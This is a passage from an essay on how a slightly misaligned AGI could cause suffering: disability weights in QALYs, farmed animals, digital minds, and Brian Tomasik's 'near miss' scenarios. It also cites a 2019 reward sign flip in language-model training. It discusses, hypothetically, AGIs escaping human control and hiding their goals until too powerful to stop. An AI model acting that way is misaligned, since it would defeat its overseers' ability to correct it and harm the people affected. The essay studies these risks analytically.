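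This dispute has affected policy. In 1992 Oregon proposed to ration treatment under Medicaid, the American health programme for low-income people, partly by quality of life. The federal government rejected the plan because it discriminated against disabled people. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with a Disability* (2019), by the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, argues that wrong assumptions about disabled people's quality of life are widespread in the United States. The council's chairman, Gallegos (2021), recommended a method that weighs several criteria separately. ICER, an American institute that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, answered that abandoning quality-of-life measures would mean ignoring what patients say about living with an illness.

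Even people who accept QALYs should worry about an AGI that gets a weight slightly wrong. Suppose that 0.8 is the right weight for a disability, but the AGI uses 0.75 because it learned from people who underestimate life with that disability. Two patients are competing for the same treatment, which would give a disabled patient 20 more years and the other patient 15.5 years in full health. The right weight gives the disabled patient 16 QALYs, but the AGI would count only 15, so if it maximizes QALYs it would treat the other patient.

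| Weight the AGI uses | Disabled patient's gain | Other patient's gain | Who gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (correct) | 16 QALYs | 15.5 QALYs | Disabled patient |
| 0.75 (slightly too low) | 15 QALYs | 15.5 QALYs | Other patient |

The error matters only when the choice is close. If the other patient's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 QALYs, the error changes one decision in 30. In a million such decisions, about 33,000 disabled people would lose a treatment they should have had. Together they would lose about 530,000 QALYs, and the other patients would gain about 517,000. The total benefit of the health service would fall by less than 0.1%, so a manager who watched only the total would probably never notice.

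Doctors make larger errors than this, but their errors vary. One doctor undervalues life in a wheelchair and another doesn't, so a patient can ask for a second opinion, and a colleague may notice the difference. Young and Matthews warn that a biased model would lack this variation. But doctors can also share a prejudice, as the medical students' beliefs about pain suggest. A written weight is easy to correct once people find the mistake, but one that a model has learned without anyone stating it, like Gemini's response to ZIP codes, is much harder to find.

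People would also disagree about whether the AGI was misaligned. Someone who accepts QALYs would see only the missing 0.05 as an error, but by Harris's standards the AGI would be treating disabled people unjustly even with the correct weight.

### Values that leave out animals

The hospital algorithm that used cost to measure need had the wrong target, but its makers presumably wanted to help sick people. Most of the people who decide how farmed animals live, by contrast, deliberately give the animals' suffering little weight.

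*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) divides the ways AI could cause great suffering into three groups. People could misuse AI, for instance to repress others or run factory farms more efficiently. An AI with the wrong goals could escape human control and exploit people, or hurt them as a side effect. The third group, which is the paper's main worry and which it describes as the most overlooked, is AI that escapes control but has the values people gave it, when those values don't make preventing suffering a priority.

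They argue that present societies tolerate a great deal of intense suffering, so an AI that learned its values from them would tolerate it too. The AI would also have far more power to act on those values, which could mean more factory farms or more wild animals living painful lives. It could also make those values permanent, "preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this value lock-in, the freezing of present moral and political views before humanity has had time to improve them. For example, an AI that faithfully served the values of American lawmakers in 1800 would have protected slavery.

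Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete goals suggests how an AGI could cause suffering without being cruel. If an AGI had to produce eggs as cheaply as possible and its goal left out the hens, it would take away their space and comfort wherever that saved money. The Center for Reducing Suffering reviewed documents on AI governance and found that they systematically leave out animals' interests. Where the documents mention animals, they usually treat them as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem.

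The argument is strong about the direction of the danger but weaker about its permanence. Lock-in requires that nobody can change the AI's values later. An AI that kept asking people what they wanted, and did it, would treat animals better if people came to care about them more. But animals can't complain, so they would depend on people to complain for them.

We also don't know which values an AI would learn. Many people say they oppose cruelty to animals but buy the cheapest meat. An AI that learned from what they say might treat hens better than today's farms do, but one that learned from what they buy would not. Jonleighton and david-veldran acknowledge that present values vary, but their conclusion depends on which of those values an AI learns.

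The original claim was about people lower down the social scale, so it applies to hens only if that scale includes other species. The interests of poor people and animals can conflict. If an AGI gave every hen more space, eggs would cost more, which would most affect people who spend much of their income on food. An AGI could avoid the conflict by making a cheap substitute for eggs, or governments could compensate poor households, but neither would be part of a goal that covered only the welfare of hens.

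### Digital minds

Computer programs might also suffer one day, although nobody knows how to tell. An 80,000 Hours interview about digital minds with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses the possibility of programs whose experiences never feel good or bad, and of programs that pursue goals skilfully without experiencing anything. Because software is easy to copy, a mistake about whether one program suffers could apply to billions of copies.

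Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain program suffers when it runs, and a company runs a billion copies. The expected number of suffering copies is ten million. But the copies are alike, so either all of them suffer or, more probably, none do. People disagree about how much to sacrifice to guard against the small chance that all billion suffer. An AGI that ignored this chance would create as many copies as its other goals required. One that gave it too much weight might spend money on programs that feel nothing instead of helping people who certainly suffer.

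### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that an AGI with an almost correct goal could be worse than one with a completely wrong goal. He uses the term "near miss" for an AGI whose goal is almost right, but wrong in a disastrous way.

In Tomasik's first example, SignFlip, people give an AGI a perfect formula for everything humanity values and tell it to maximize the result, but an error turns a plus into a minus and the AGI minimizes it instead. A more accurate formula makes the outcome worse, because it also specifies more exactly what people dread. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, but he points out that people do make such mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to reply that a fraudulent email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

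In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates enormous numbers of creatures with something like depression or severe anxiety. Each creature would suffer much less than the victims in SignFlip, because the AGI isn't trying to hurt them.

An AGI with a nearly correct idea of happiness would fill the universe with creatures that can suffer. The result could be severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far, which Sotala and Gloor (2017) call a suffering risk. An AGI with an unrelated goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might kill everyone but would have less reason to create new minds.

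Tomasik roughly calculates when it would be dangerous to teach an AGI to oppose suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching the AGI to prevent suffering can remove at most that millionth. But if its goal is reversed and it maximizes suffering instead, suffering rises to the physical limit. Teaching it this goal therefore does more harm than good, on average, if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million. A reversal is less of a risk for someone who wants to create more happiness, because the universe contains little happiness to lose compared with what it could hold.

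The same reasoning makes the effect of alignment research uncertain. With no research, an AGI's goals would probably be nowhere near human values, so a near miss would be unlikely, and perfect research would prevent any miss at all. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower it. Tomasik suggests working specifically on avoiding near misses, and doesn't conclude that people should stop alignment research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists AI designs that reduce this danger among the more robust ways to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

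He also doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. A nearly aligned AGI might keep the human horror of torture and avoid the worst agonies, while one that maximized paperclips might simulate suffering animals or people whenever that helped it plan. A near-miss AGI might also misunderstand what makes a creature conscious and fill the universe with things that feel nothing. He calls his own calculation simplistic.

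### How likely are such errors?

Sign errors do happen in AI training. In 2019 OpenAI reported that a programming mistake had reversed a small language model's reward during overnight training. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward taught the model to write nothing else. They noticed the next day. An AGI that wanted the opposite of everything its makers valued would be about the easiest failure to detect, unless it was clever enough to hide its goals, but detecting it wouldn't help if it had already become too powerful to stop.

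Modern systems also don't contain a formula for human values with one sign that could flip. Their goals come from many rounds of training on many kinds of task, so a mistake in one round would more likely damage part of what they had learned than reverse all of it. SignFlip is therefore improbable, though it is hard to say whether the chance is below one in a million. MisconfiguredMinds is more plausible, because the AGI's idea of happiness would only have to be slightly wrong, and philosophers have not agreed on the right one. But people would also have to ask an AGI to create vast numbers of new minds, which few now want.

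Neither example offers much support for the claim that the underprivileged would suffer most. An AGI that reversed human values, for instance, would torment the rich too. The weights on disability and the treatment of farmed animals support the claim better, because those who would suffer from the error already have less say than others.

AI could also relieve suffering, and we have to weigh that against the possible harm. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* accepts that AI could substantially reduce suffering as well as increase it, and Sotala and Gloor discuss suffering risks that a superintelligent AI might prevent. If an AGI discovered a cheap painkiller that wasn't addictive, it could do the most good in poor countries, where many people die in pain because their hospitals have no morphine. But morphine is already cheap and still isn't supplied to these patients, so a new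 drug might not reach them either.
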